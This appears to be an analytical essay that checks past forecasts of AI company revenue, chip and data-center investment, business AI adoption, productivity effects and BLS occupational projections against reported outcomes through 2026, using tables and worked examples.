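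*AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast timeline, still forecast too little revenue. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 to describe how AI might automate AI research within a few years. Todd calls it a modal forecast, meaning the single path its writers thought most likely, so its numbers can be scored. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic had about $65 billion by then. Its stock market filing supports that figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, or $68 billion annualized.

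The scenario came closer on valuation. According to a discussion on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, the scenario projected that the leading company would have $55 billion in revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, and its shares had risen 45 percent by early December, for a valuation near $2.2 trillion. Investors were therefore paying much less per dollar of revenue than the scenario assumed.

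### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion now looks too high. Anthropic had a run rate of about $81 billion on October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). Todd forecast "frontier revenue", which may include other developers, but the other specialized developers were each earning less than $1 billion a year.

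| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Combined annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | $90 billion |
| Baseline: 2025's growth repeats (4.7 × $30 billion) | $141 billion |
| Baseline: each company's own trend continues (10 × $9 billion for Anthropic, 3.4 × $20 billion for OpenAI) | $158 billion |
| Todd's median | $225 billion |
| Latest reported figures | $131 billion |

If Anthropic keeps growing as it did from July to October and OpenAI stays flat, the total will be about $144 billion at the end of the year. Both baselines would then be more accurate than both human forecasts. The comparison favors the baselines, because they use revenue figures from the end of 2025 that earlier forecasters did not have. The superforecasters' forecast will be closer than Todd's unless the total exceeds about $158 billion.

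The growth rates in the second baseline come from Epoch AI, which used them in early 2026 to predict that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the middle of the year. Epoch AI called this method aggressive because such fast growth often slows as companies get larger, and noted that both companies reportedly expected slower growth. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI on schedule, with second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

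The trends were less reliable for predicting the amount of revenue. At tenfold annual growth from $9 billion, Anthropic would have reached about $34 billion by the end of July, roughly half the actual figure. OpenAI's trend implied $41 billion, close to its reported revenue of just over $40 billion.

Growth then slowed, with Anthropic's quarterly revenue rising 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Extending the year's 7.5-fold pace in August would have given a forecast of about $205 billion for the end of December. Extrapolation gave forecasts that were too low while growth was speeding up, and it gives forecasts that are too high once growth slows. The companies' own forecasts have also been wrong. OpenAI's November figure was about 20 percent below what it had expected.

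### What counts as revenue

Annualized revenue can be far above the revenue a company collects over a year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* over the year, then:

Year's revenue / annualized revenue at year's end = (*g* − 1) / (*g* × ln *g*)

For 2025's growth of about 4.75-fold, the ratio is 0.51, so December's annualized revenue of $30.4 billion corresponds to about $15 billion collected over the year. The survey's median of $16 billion would therefore have been nearly right if respondents thought the question was about yearly revenue. Epoch AI doubts that most of them did, because the survey gave annualized figures. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to yearly revenue, and the rest were vague.

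Companies also calculate the run rate in different ways. Forlini notes that they may annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI adds subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

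Sales through partners cause a larger problem. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross accounting). OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales (net accounting). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) attributes the difference to which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

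In late September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. OpenAI had not lost any sales, but had given investors the larger number in an attempt to match Anthropic's gross method of counting revenue (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

The correction does not change the July total, because You and Bye published their figures in August, a month before the $70 billion report, and used just over $40 billion for OpenAI on its usual net basis. Actual sales support their figures. OpenAI's revenue grew about 50 percent from the second quarter to the third, to roughly $10 billion. Adding Anthropic's $17 billion gives about $27 billion for the quarter, or an annual rate of about $108 billion.

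The July total still mixes the two methods. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story, gives figures for a rough adjustment. Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025.

| Way of counting, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $65 billion | $40 billion | $105 billion |
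| Anthropic after its partners' cut | $60 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Both gross, with OpenAI raised by September's ratio of 70 to 50 | $65 billion | $56 billion | $121 billion |
| Anthropic without any sales through cloud partners | $33 billion | $40 billion | $73 billion |

The total passes the superforecasters' $90 billion in every case but the last, which leaves out money that Anthropic earns. The *AI 2027* forecast of $38 billion was also too low on either method, since Anthropic's revenue was at least $60 billion. The survey's outcome for 2025 predates the disputed report. The correction makes Todd's forecast look worse, because revenue would now have to rise 72 percent, instead of 49 percent, from the latest figures to reach $225 billion. Anthropic's lead in the second quarter also depends partly on accounting. Raising OpenAI's revenue by the same ratio would cut the lead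 from $4.9 billion to about $2.2 billion.

### Chips and data centers

Most forecasts of AI investment made in 2023 and 2024 were also too low. Ben Bajarin of the analyst firm Creative Strategies compared a set of them with later figures (*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, 2026).

| What was forecast | Date of forecast | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales, 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion |
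| World chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion |
| Memory chip sales, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion |
| AI computing chips, 2027 | June 2023 | $125 billion | $75.2 billion of Nvidia data center revenue in one quarter of 2026 |
| Data center investment worldwide, 2027 | May 2024 | $500 billion | $448 billion by five US companies in 2025, on all capital projects |

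The first three rows compare a forecast with an outcome for the same year, but the last two do not, because 2027 has not begun and the categories differ. Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and complete systems as well as chips, but even if only half of it counted, four quarters at that rate would total $150 billion, which is above the 2027 forecast. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, so spending on data centers probably passed the 2027 forecast well ahead of time.

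Forecasts of total chip sales were much more accurate than forecasts of AI chip sales. The forecast of world chip sales was 2 percent too high for 2024 and about 10 percent too low for 2025, while the AI chip forecast looks likely to be wrong by a factor of two or more. The January 2024 forecast might have been accurate enough for a government planning tax revenue from the whole chip industry, but it would not have been for a company deciding how many AI chip factories to build.

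Bajarin's evidence is limited because he chose which old forecasts to review, named few of the forecasters, and works for a firm that sells research on this market. But he carefully separates outcomes from revised forecasts. For example, analysts in August 2023 expected that in 2025 the industry would have capacity for 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month of CoWoS, a method of packaging AI chips. By January 2025, a newer model projected more than 80,000 by the end of that year. The increase shows only that analysts changed their forecasts. The 2023 analysts also saw little chance that packaging would remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. They were wrong, since the chipmaker TSMC still described it in July 2026 as limiting customers' growth.

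Spending forecasts can also be wrong because of prices. Bajarin expects the number of chips sold to rise only 25 to 30 percent from 2025 to 2028, while the average price nearly triples. A forecaster who predicted the number of chips exactly but missed the price increase would badly underestimate spending.

Contracts give investment forecasters some information that revenue forecasters lack. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current annualized revenue. Anthropic's ability to pay therefore depends on revenue growth, which nobody has forecast reliably.

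### What AI revenue says about the rest of the economy

AI companies' revenue is what their customers pay, and the customers may gain much more or less than that. Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 a year for an AI service that saves 300 hours of work, each costing the firm $60. The firm gains $8,000 after paying for the service. If its lawyers instead spend as much time correcting the AI's mistakes as they save, the firm loses $10,000, but the AI company's revenue is the same.

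Lower prices can reduce revenue while increasing customers' gains. If competition halved the price, the AI company would collect $5,000 and the law firm's gain would rise to $13,000. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers kept that money, so a forecaster who used revenue to measure AI's benefits would have counted their savings as a loss.

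Revenue is some evidence of benefits, since customers who keep paying presumably expect to get at least their money's worth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". The newsletter's author replied that the two companies' combined revenue, then about $60 billion a year, was enormous for such a young technology but small for models with such high benchmark scores. On this view, difficulties in putting AI to work were holding back its effects.

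A forecast's accuracy about revenue has not been a good guide to its accuracy about other outcomes. Revenue exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, but the writers' later estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was below their forecast, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level. Todd was too cautious about benchmarks and probably too optimistic about revenue, but correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

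The AI industry is also still small compared with the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, and they put AI revenue at around one-thousandth of world output. A 50% error in a forecast of AI revenue would therefore barely change a forecast of world GDP. At recent growth rates, this would not be true for long. If revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow a great deal or AI will reshape the economy.

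Customers' spending on AI has also outpaced their use of it at scale. Bajarin estimates that companies will spend $175 billion to $200 billion on generative AI in 2026. That is somewhat above a 2023 forecast of about $150 billion within three years, but his estimate covers more kinds of spending. Forecasts of when companies would put AI into regular production were too early. In one survey, chief technology officers expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024, but later surveys of chief information officers found 30 percent in production that year and 39 percent in 2025.

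## Adoption and productivity in the industries that use AI

The US Census Bureau found that only about 18 percent of American firms used AI of any kind at the end of 2025, less than half the 39 percent in the survey of chief information officers. Such gaps are common, and a forecast of adoption can look right or wrong depending on which figure the scorer uses.

### How many firms use AI

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which collects about 20,000 answers every two weeks and counts each firm equally. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the BTOS with two other surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI at work. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty surveys executives and gives more weight to firms with more employees.

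Suppose a town has a bank with 990 employees that uses AI and a ten-person shop that doesn't. Half of the town's firms use AI, but 99 percent of its workers are at a firm that does. If 400 people at the bank use AI themselves, the share of workers using it is 40 percent. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers.

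Payment records provide another measure of adoption. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a customer as an adopter in any month the customer pays for an AI product. Ramp cannot see the use of free tools or employees' personal accounts, and its customers are not a random sample of firms. The table combines its figures with those from the surveys and from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

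| Measure | What it counts | All industries | Information | Finance | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, May 2026 | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 19.8% | 39.7% | 33.9% | 14% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% | 79.9% | 73.7% | 49.9% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI on the job | 41% | | 63% | |
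| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% | | | |

The three industries rank in the same order in the Census Bureau's BTOS and in Ramp's data, but the adoption rates differ by a factor of two in information and more than three in retail. A forecast that half of retailers would use AI by autumn 2026 would have been almost exactly right by Ramp's count and far too high by BTOS's.

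Allen thinks the gaps come mainly from differences in whom the surveys sample and how they weight the answers. But weighting by employment closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the BTOS answers this way and gets 32 percent. Executives may also report more AI use because they know more about it than other respondents do, or because they feel pressure to report it.

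Question wording matters as much. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it had used AI in "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent. Allen's figures imply that it rose from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing. Professional firms therefore went from being almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times as likely.

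Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that about 4 percent of EU firms use AI in production and five times as many, or about 20 percent, use it for some purpose. The paper applied this ratio to the old US question about use in production and estimated that 34 percent of American firms used AI for any purpose. When the Census Bureau asked firms directly about use for any purpose, half that share reported using AI.

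AI developers can also measure use of their own products. Anthropic's AI Usage Index divides each country's use of its Claude models by its working-age population, with the world average set at 1. In *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, Davis reports values at the end of 2025 of 3.69 for the US and 1.85 for the EU, where countries ranged from 1.41 in Poland to 3.05 in Estonia. The index covers only one company's products, so a country whose users prefer ChatGPT will score low.

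Adoption rates also count light and heavy users alike. Among Ramp's customers that paid for AI in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee that month, while the top 1 percent spent about $9,568.

### The logistic curve and its ceiling

Forecasters often assume that adoption, like benchmark scores, follows an S-shaped logistic curve, with growth slowing as few potential users remain. The formula allows for a ceiling below 100 percent:

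Share using the technology = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, the share that eventually adopts; *m* is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling; *r* sets the speed of adoption; and e is about 2.718.

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) reports a BTOS rate of AI use of 3.7 percent in September 2023. Later figures from Allen and the St. Louis Fed, all for the old question, make it possible to fit curves to the first two years. The table shows two curves. One has a ceiling of 30 percent, with *r* = 0.6 and *m* 3.3 years after September 2023. The other has a ceiling of 90 percent, with *r* = 0.5 and *m* 6.3 years after September 2023.

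| Date | BTOS, old question | Curve with a 30% ceiling | Curve with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| September 2024 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Early 2025 | 7% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| September 2025 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| September 2026 | | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| September 2028 | | 22.0% | 30.9% |
| September 2033 | | 29.5% | 77.8% |

Both curves stay within 0.4 points of the data. A logistic curve far below its ceiling grows almost exponentially, so a faster rate and an earlier midpoint can offset a lower ceiling. After three years, the curves are still less than a point apart. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the standard error of a BTOS rate for a single sector at 1 to 3 points, so a forecaster could not tell the curves apart at the sector level. No one will learn which curve was right, because the Census Bureau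 no longer asks the old question.

A temporary plateau in adoption can also be mistaken for its ceiling. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that adoption had stalled at 45 percent in November 2025 and suggested that the effect of the latest model improvements had faded. A curve fitted to that plateau would have had a ceiling of about 45 percent, but adoption was 55.9 percent ten months later. Ramp revised its method in between, which may account for part of the rise.

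In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled*, Ramp said it was shifting its focus to spending per employee because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own index rose 12.1 points in the year to September 2026. At that pace, it would take more than three more years to reach 100 percent, though the true share may be higher because of free use.

Older technologies give little guidance about how far or how fast AI adoption will go. Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78 percent of capacity, while 60 years after the first industrial robot, only 12 percent of US manufacturing plants used robots. The mix of firms also changes, so a curve fitted to existing firms would miss the effect of new ones that start out using AI. JPMorganChase found in its payment records that small businesses in its 2025 cohort reached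 10 percent adoption in six months, while the 2019 cohort took more than six years.

### Firms' own plans as forecasts

The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. These expectations can be checked quickly against actual use, and the early ones were too high. In February 2024, 5.4 percent of firms used AI, and about 6.6 percent expected to by early fall. Allen's figures imply that the actual rate in September was about 5.7 percent. The firms' expectations were therefore about 0.9 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about 0.3 points too low.

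Highfill and Samuels compare firms' expected and actual AI use from 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and then close to their expectations. TechInformed reports that in late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast that use would stay at about 18 percent would have been roughly 3 points too low.

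*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the average error in predictions of AI use at no more than 2 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate over the year to September 2025, when use rose by 3.9 points under the old question, or about 2 points every six months.

Firms' plans to use AI were most useful for forecasting at a turning point. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up. A forecaster extending the trend in actual use would have missed the change.

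Firms' plans to use AI are less reliable as forecasts for single industries. In November 2025, manufacturers, wholesalers and educational services expected their rates of AI use to rise 5 to 6 percentage points in six months, while finance and professional services expected about 3. Both of the latter underestimated their growth, but differences this small are hard to test because they are close to the survey's standard errors. The Census Bureau found that most sectors' rates had stayed fairly steady through May 2026.

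LEAP, the expert panel that underestimated benchmark scores, also underestimated the use of AI at work. The panel forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI would assist, as measured by the Real-Time Population Survey or a similar study. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* gives the median forecasts as 4 percent for 2025, 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030. According to Todd, the figure at the end of 2025 was 5.7 percent.

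The share was already about 4.1 percent in November 2024, so the experts' forecast was no better than assuming no change. To reach the 2027 forecast from 5.7 percent, the share would have to grow only 18 percent a year, about half the recent pace, so that forecast now looks low. Reaching the 2030 forecast would take growth of about 26 percent a year. Todd's own forecast of 12 percent by 2027 is closer to the recent trend.

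Firms' reasons for adopting AI have not reliably predicted later outcomes in their industries. Highfill and Samuels compared adopters' stated motives for 2016 to 2018 with later industry data. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount in industries where firms had wanted to automate labor.

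### The record of official industry projections

BLS has evaluated its industry employment projections for several ten-year periods, all of which began long before generative AI spread. It compares them with a baseline, a straight line fitted to each industry's employment over the previous ten years (BLS, *Methods of Projections Evaluation*). The projections for 2014 to 2024 were more accurate than the baseline in 12 of 16 major sectors (BLS, *Industry Projections Evaluation*). Those for 2012 to 2022 were more accurate in 10 of 16. The projections for the periods ending in 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018 also beat the baseline in most sectors, although BLS's *Industry Projections* describes "sizable errors" for both methods.

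| Sector | Jobs in 2024, millions | BLS projection | Trend baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm wage and salary jobs | 158.6 | 149.1 | 137.9 |
| Information | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.13 |
| Financial activities | 9.17 | 8.49 | 7.27 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 6.66 | 4.78 | 4.61 |
| Construction | 8.21 | 6.93 | 3.49 |
| Federal government | 3.00 | 2.35 | 2.91 |

Across the 16 sectors, BLS's skill score for 2014 to 2024 works out to about 0.78. But construction and manufacturing account for two-thirds of the baseline's squared error. The ten years before 2014 included the Great Recession, and the straight-line baseline projected that those job losses would continue for another decade. Without these two sectors, the skill score is 0.50.

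BLS was worse at projecting whether employment would grow or shrink. It got the direction right in 11 of the 16 sectors, or 69 percent. Only mining lost jobs, so predicting growth in every sector would have been right for 15 of them. For occupational groups, BLS got the direction right 86 percent of the time.

BLS projected total job growth of 0.6 percent a year, but the actual rate was 1.3 percent. Its projections were too low in 12 of the 16 sectors, so the errors only partly canceled, and projected total employment was still 6 percent too low. Errors for single sectors ranged from almost zero in wholesale trade to 58 percent in mining, with transportation and warehousing at 28 percent.

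### Whether heavier users became more productive

A forecaster in 2023 could have predicted that productivity would grow faster in the industries most exposed to AI, and would have been right about the direction. Davis finds that labor productivity has grown 3.7 percent a year since early 2024 in the three sectors with the highest exposure scores (information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services), compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy.

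Data on actual AI use give a similar result. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026) compares industries' AI-use rates in the BTOS with their productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. On average, annual productivity growth was about 2 percentage points higher in industries with a use rate 10 points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

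The harder test is whether AI use predicts anything that past trends do not. According to Axios (2026), Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that sectors with high AI adoption were already growing faster before the pandemic. Davis's gap is 2 points a year. If the three sectors had already been growing 1.8 points faster, only 0.2 points would be left to attribute to AI or anything else, and the old trend would have ranked the sectors correctly without any data on AI.

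In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) used their worker survey to look for AI's effects in the wider economy. Quality Digest reports that they compared each industry's productivity growth with its prepandemic trend. Productivity grew 2.7 percent faster relative to trend in industries with 1 percent higher time savings from generative AI. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation in growth relative to trend.

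Results also depend on when the comparison starts. In a summary on interest.co.nz, researchers report that the industries more exposed to AI in each US state pulled ahead from 2021, before ChatGPT, and they credit earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, considers the jump and fall in measured productivity during the pandemic mostly spurious, a result of changes in who was working and how heavily firms used their resources. A comparison that starts in 2021 may pick up some of these spurious changes.

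*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds in its main model that AI-intensive industries became more productive after 2021. The results were weaker with a different date for AI's spread, and the paper had only two years of data after 2021.

The results also depend on how AI use is measured. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, found stronger output growth after 2020 in the combinations of state and industry where more workers reported frequent AI use. Industry rates of AI use from the BTOS did not show the same pattern. The paper's measures of use come from 2025 and 2026 and its output data end in 2024, so growing industries may simply have taken up AI more readily.

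Labor productivity may grow faster because workers have more equipment. *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, by Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas, covers 59 industries from 2021 to 2024. AI exposure had a strong positive relationship with labor productivity growth but no statistically significant relationship with growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The more exposed industries had also added more computers and other information-processing equipment. A forecast of faster labor productivity growth in exposed industries would have been right, but a forecast of faster TFP growth remains unproven.

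AI can do the same tasks in Europe as in the US, but Davis finds no relationship between a sector's exposure to AI and its productivity growth in the EU as a whole. Among individual countries, the relationship is stronger where people use Claude more, and the US fits this pattern. This is better evidence for AI's influence than the US data alone, because a worldwide boom in finance or software would have raised productivity in low-use countries too. But countries that use Claude heavily may differ from others in ways that also raise productivity, and Davis acknowledges that the pattern doesn't prove causation.

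AI use predicts much less accurately which industries drive the national total. Çakır Melek and Miller found that it accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than information's, despite lower AI use. A small group of industries produced the whole net gain, while the lowest-contributing industries, which together make up about 64 percent of the economy's output, added nothing on balance.

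*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment in the past three years. But executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than half a point a year, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees instead expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

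### Software, data centers and customer support

The information sector includes software publishers, data processing firms, broadcasters and phone companies. In its latest two scored rounds, BLS projected that the sector would lose jobs, but the sector gained jobs both times. BLS's current projection of 25.1 percent growth by 2035 covers only one part of the sector, computing infrastructure and data processing.

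Early data on technology jobs point the other way. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity, because the job cuts had continued after firms corrected their pandemic overhiring. Tedeschi's explanation is that firms are getting more out of equipment they already own, including servers and AI chips, which would also raise output per hour. A single quarter's data for a broader group of industries is weak evidence against a ten-year projection for data processing.

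Within the information sector, Çakır Melek and Miller found that productivity gains had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications to data processing, hosting and publishing, which includes software. In professional services, computer systems design was one of the main sources of gains. A forecast for software could therefore be right when a forecast for the whole information sector is wrong.

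Forecasts that AI will rapidly take over customer support are even harder to check with industry data, because much of this work happens inside banks, retailers and phone companies. Suppose support takes up 5 percent of a bank's working hours and AI halves it. The bank's labor productivity would rise by about 2.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is less than one percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes in finance. A supplement that the Census Bureau added to the BTOS in November 2025 covers AI use in 15 business functions, including customer service, so it can at least track adoption there.

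## Occupational forecasts made before language models

BLS projects employment by occupation as well as by industry, and these projections have been checked against outcomes for longer than any other job forecasts. They began as career advice for veterans after the G.I. Bill of 1944, when the Veterans' Administration asked for a manual on the outlook for different trades and professions (BLS 1999). The manual became the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, which BLS revised every two years from 1957. According to Rosenthal (1997), BLS compares its old projections with the outcome each time a target year arrives. It did not evaluate its projections for 2010 to 2020 because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 figures.

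Nearly all of this record predates language models, so it shows how well people could forecast occupations when technology was changing at a more ordinary pace.

### How BLS projects an occupation

BLS projects occupational employment in two steps. Its economists first project how many people each industry will employ. They then project each industry's staffing pattern, meaning the share of its jobs in each occupation, and add up each occupation's jobs across all industries.

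Suppose insurers employ a million people, 5 percent of whom are claims clerks. If BLS expects the industry to grow 10 percent and the clerks' share to fall to 4.5 percent, it projects 49,500 clerks, 1 percent fewer than today. If the share falls as expected but the industry grows 20 percent, there will be 54,000 clerks, 8 percent more than today. A forecaster who is right about how software changes the work can therefore still be wrong about whether the number of clerks rises or falls, by misjudging the industry's growth. BLS describes industry growth as the main factor in how fast occupations grow.

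BLS accounts for new technology mainly through the staffing pattern. Its analysts look for reasons an industry might need more or fewer people in each occupation. Their research has changed the projections for photographic process workers, for example. But BLS generally makes such adjustments only where it finds convincing evidence, and otherwise assumes that technology will progress at its past pace. It acknowledges that AI could speed up that progress.

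### The projections for 2014 to 2024

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that occupations grew by an average of 12.9 percent over the decade, about twice the 6.5 percent that BLS had projected. BLS attributes the gap to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic, since its method assumes stable growth and full employment in the target year.

BLS correctly projected whether 86 percent of the 22 major occupational groups, such as sales or legal work, would grow or decline. That is only slightly better than forecasting growth for every group, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 groups grew. BLS projected that two groups would decline, and four did.

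BLS was right about direction 77 percent of the time in its previous evaluation, which covered 2012 to 2022. The figure rose to 86 percent in the newer evaluation. The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) attributes the rise to a change in method, so it doesn't show that the forecasts improved. BLS had previously dropped every occupation whose official code had changed, but this time it matched old codes to new ones.

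BLS also compares its projections with a baseline in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share of all jobs. This comparison excludes the error in total employment and measures only how well BLS predicted which occupations' shares would grow or shrink. BLS adds up the absolute differences between projected and actual shares. Half of that sum is the percentage of jobs that the forecast put in the wrong occupation, because each misplaced job counts once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

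| Jobs in the wrong place in 2024 | BLS projection | Baseline: shares don't change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 major groups | 4.8% | 5.8% | 17% |
| Detailed occupations | 9.8% | 10.6% | 7% |

BLS did slightly better than the baseline at both levels, with a smaller advantage for detailed occupations than for groups. Its projections were closer than the baseline for 13 of the 22 groups and 475 of the 820 detailed occupations.

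Most of the BLS projections' net gain in accuracy over assuming no change, at the group level, came from production workers, health care practitioners, and office and administrative support. Even in office support, BLS projected less than a third of the 2.07-percentage-point fall in the group's share of all jobs, missing by 1.44 points. For management occupations, whose share also changed by more than 2 points, the projection was slightly worse than assuming no change.

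### Earlier decades and smaller places

BLS's projections to 1995 had similar faults. Veneri (1997) found that they got the direction of change right for all nine major occupational groups but were too low for six, and judged them too conservative.

Direction is harder to get right for single occupations. The *Handbook* of 1990–91 sorted occupations into six bands by expected growth from 1988 to 2000, ranging from a decline of at least 4 percent to an increase of at least 31 percent. BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003) counted how many bands separated forecast from actual growth for each of 338 occupations. The last column of the table shows the result expected from random guessing if all six bands were equally common.

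| Distance from the forecast band | Occupations | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same band | 87 | 56 |
| One band away | 100 | 94 |
| Two | 74 | 75 |
| Three | 49 | 56 |
| Four | 16 | 38 |
| Five | 12 | 19 |

The BLS forecasts were better than guessing, mainly because they made fewer very large errors. But BLS was off by four or five growth bands for 28 occupations, while a forecaster who put every occupation in the band "about as fast as average" could never have been off by more than three. In 12 of the 28 cases, BLS expected an occupation to grow much faster than average and it shrank, or expected it to shrink and it grew much faster than average.

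The Cleveland Fed tested projections at an even finer level, by occupation within each state. The test covered 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024, or 16,398 state-occupation pairs. It compared BLS's national projections, the states' own projections, and a baseline that extended each occupation's 2009–2014 growth forward.

| | National projection | State projection | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|
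| Average miss, in percentage points | 28.2 | 28.5 | 34.7 |
| Direction right | About 60% | About 60% | About 50% |
| Correlation with actual growth | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Average forecast (actual growth was 8.3%) | 5.2% | 10.6% | 8.7% |

The typical miss was more than three times as large as average growth. A correlation of 0.23 means the national projections account for about 5 percent of the differences in growth. State agencies know more about local employers, but their projections were no more accurate on average. Their accuracy varied widely, with an average miss of under 23 points in Connecticut and Wyoming and 40.9 points in Idaho.

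The past trend was nearly useless for forecasting single occupations, but the average of its forecasts came closest to the actual average because its large errors mostly canceled. The trend had an unusually poor starting point, because 2009 was the end of a deep recession. Some of every forecast's error probably comes from the outcome data, since survey estimates for a small occupation in a small state are imprecise.

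### How much the projections add to past trends

*How Predictable Is Job Destruction?*, a 2025 working paper by economist Maxim Massenkoff, checks whether the *Handbook*'s outlooks came true. The outlooks got the direction right nearly 70 percent of the time. About 58 percent of US occupations grew between 1999 and 2018, so a forecast of growth for every occupation would have been right that often over the period. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, describe the forecasts as "directionally correct" but adding little to a straight-line extension of past trends.

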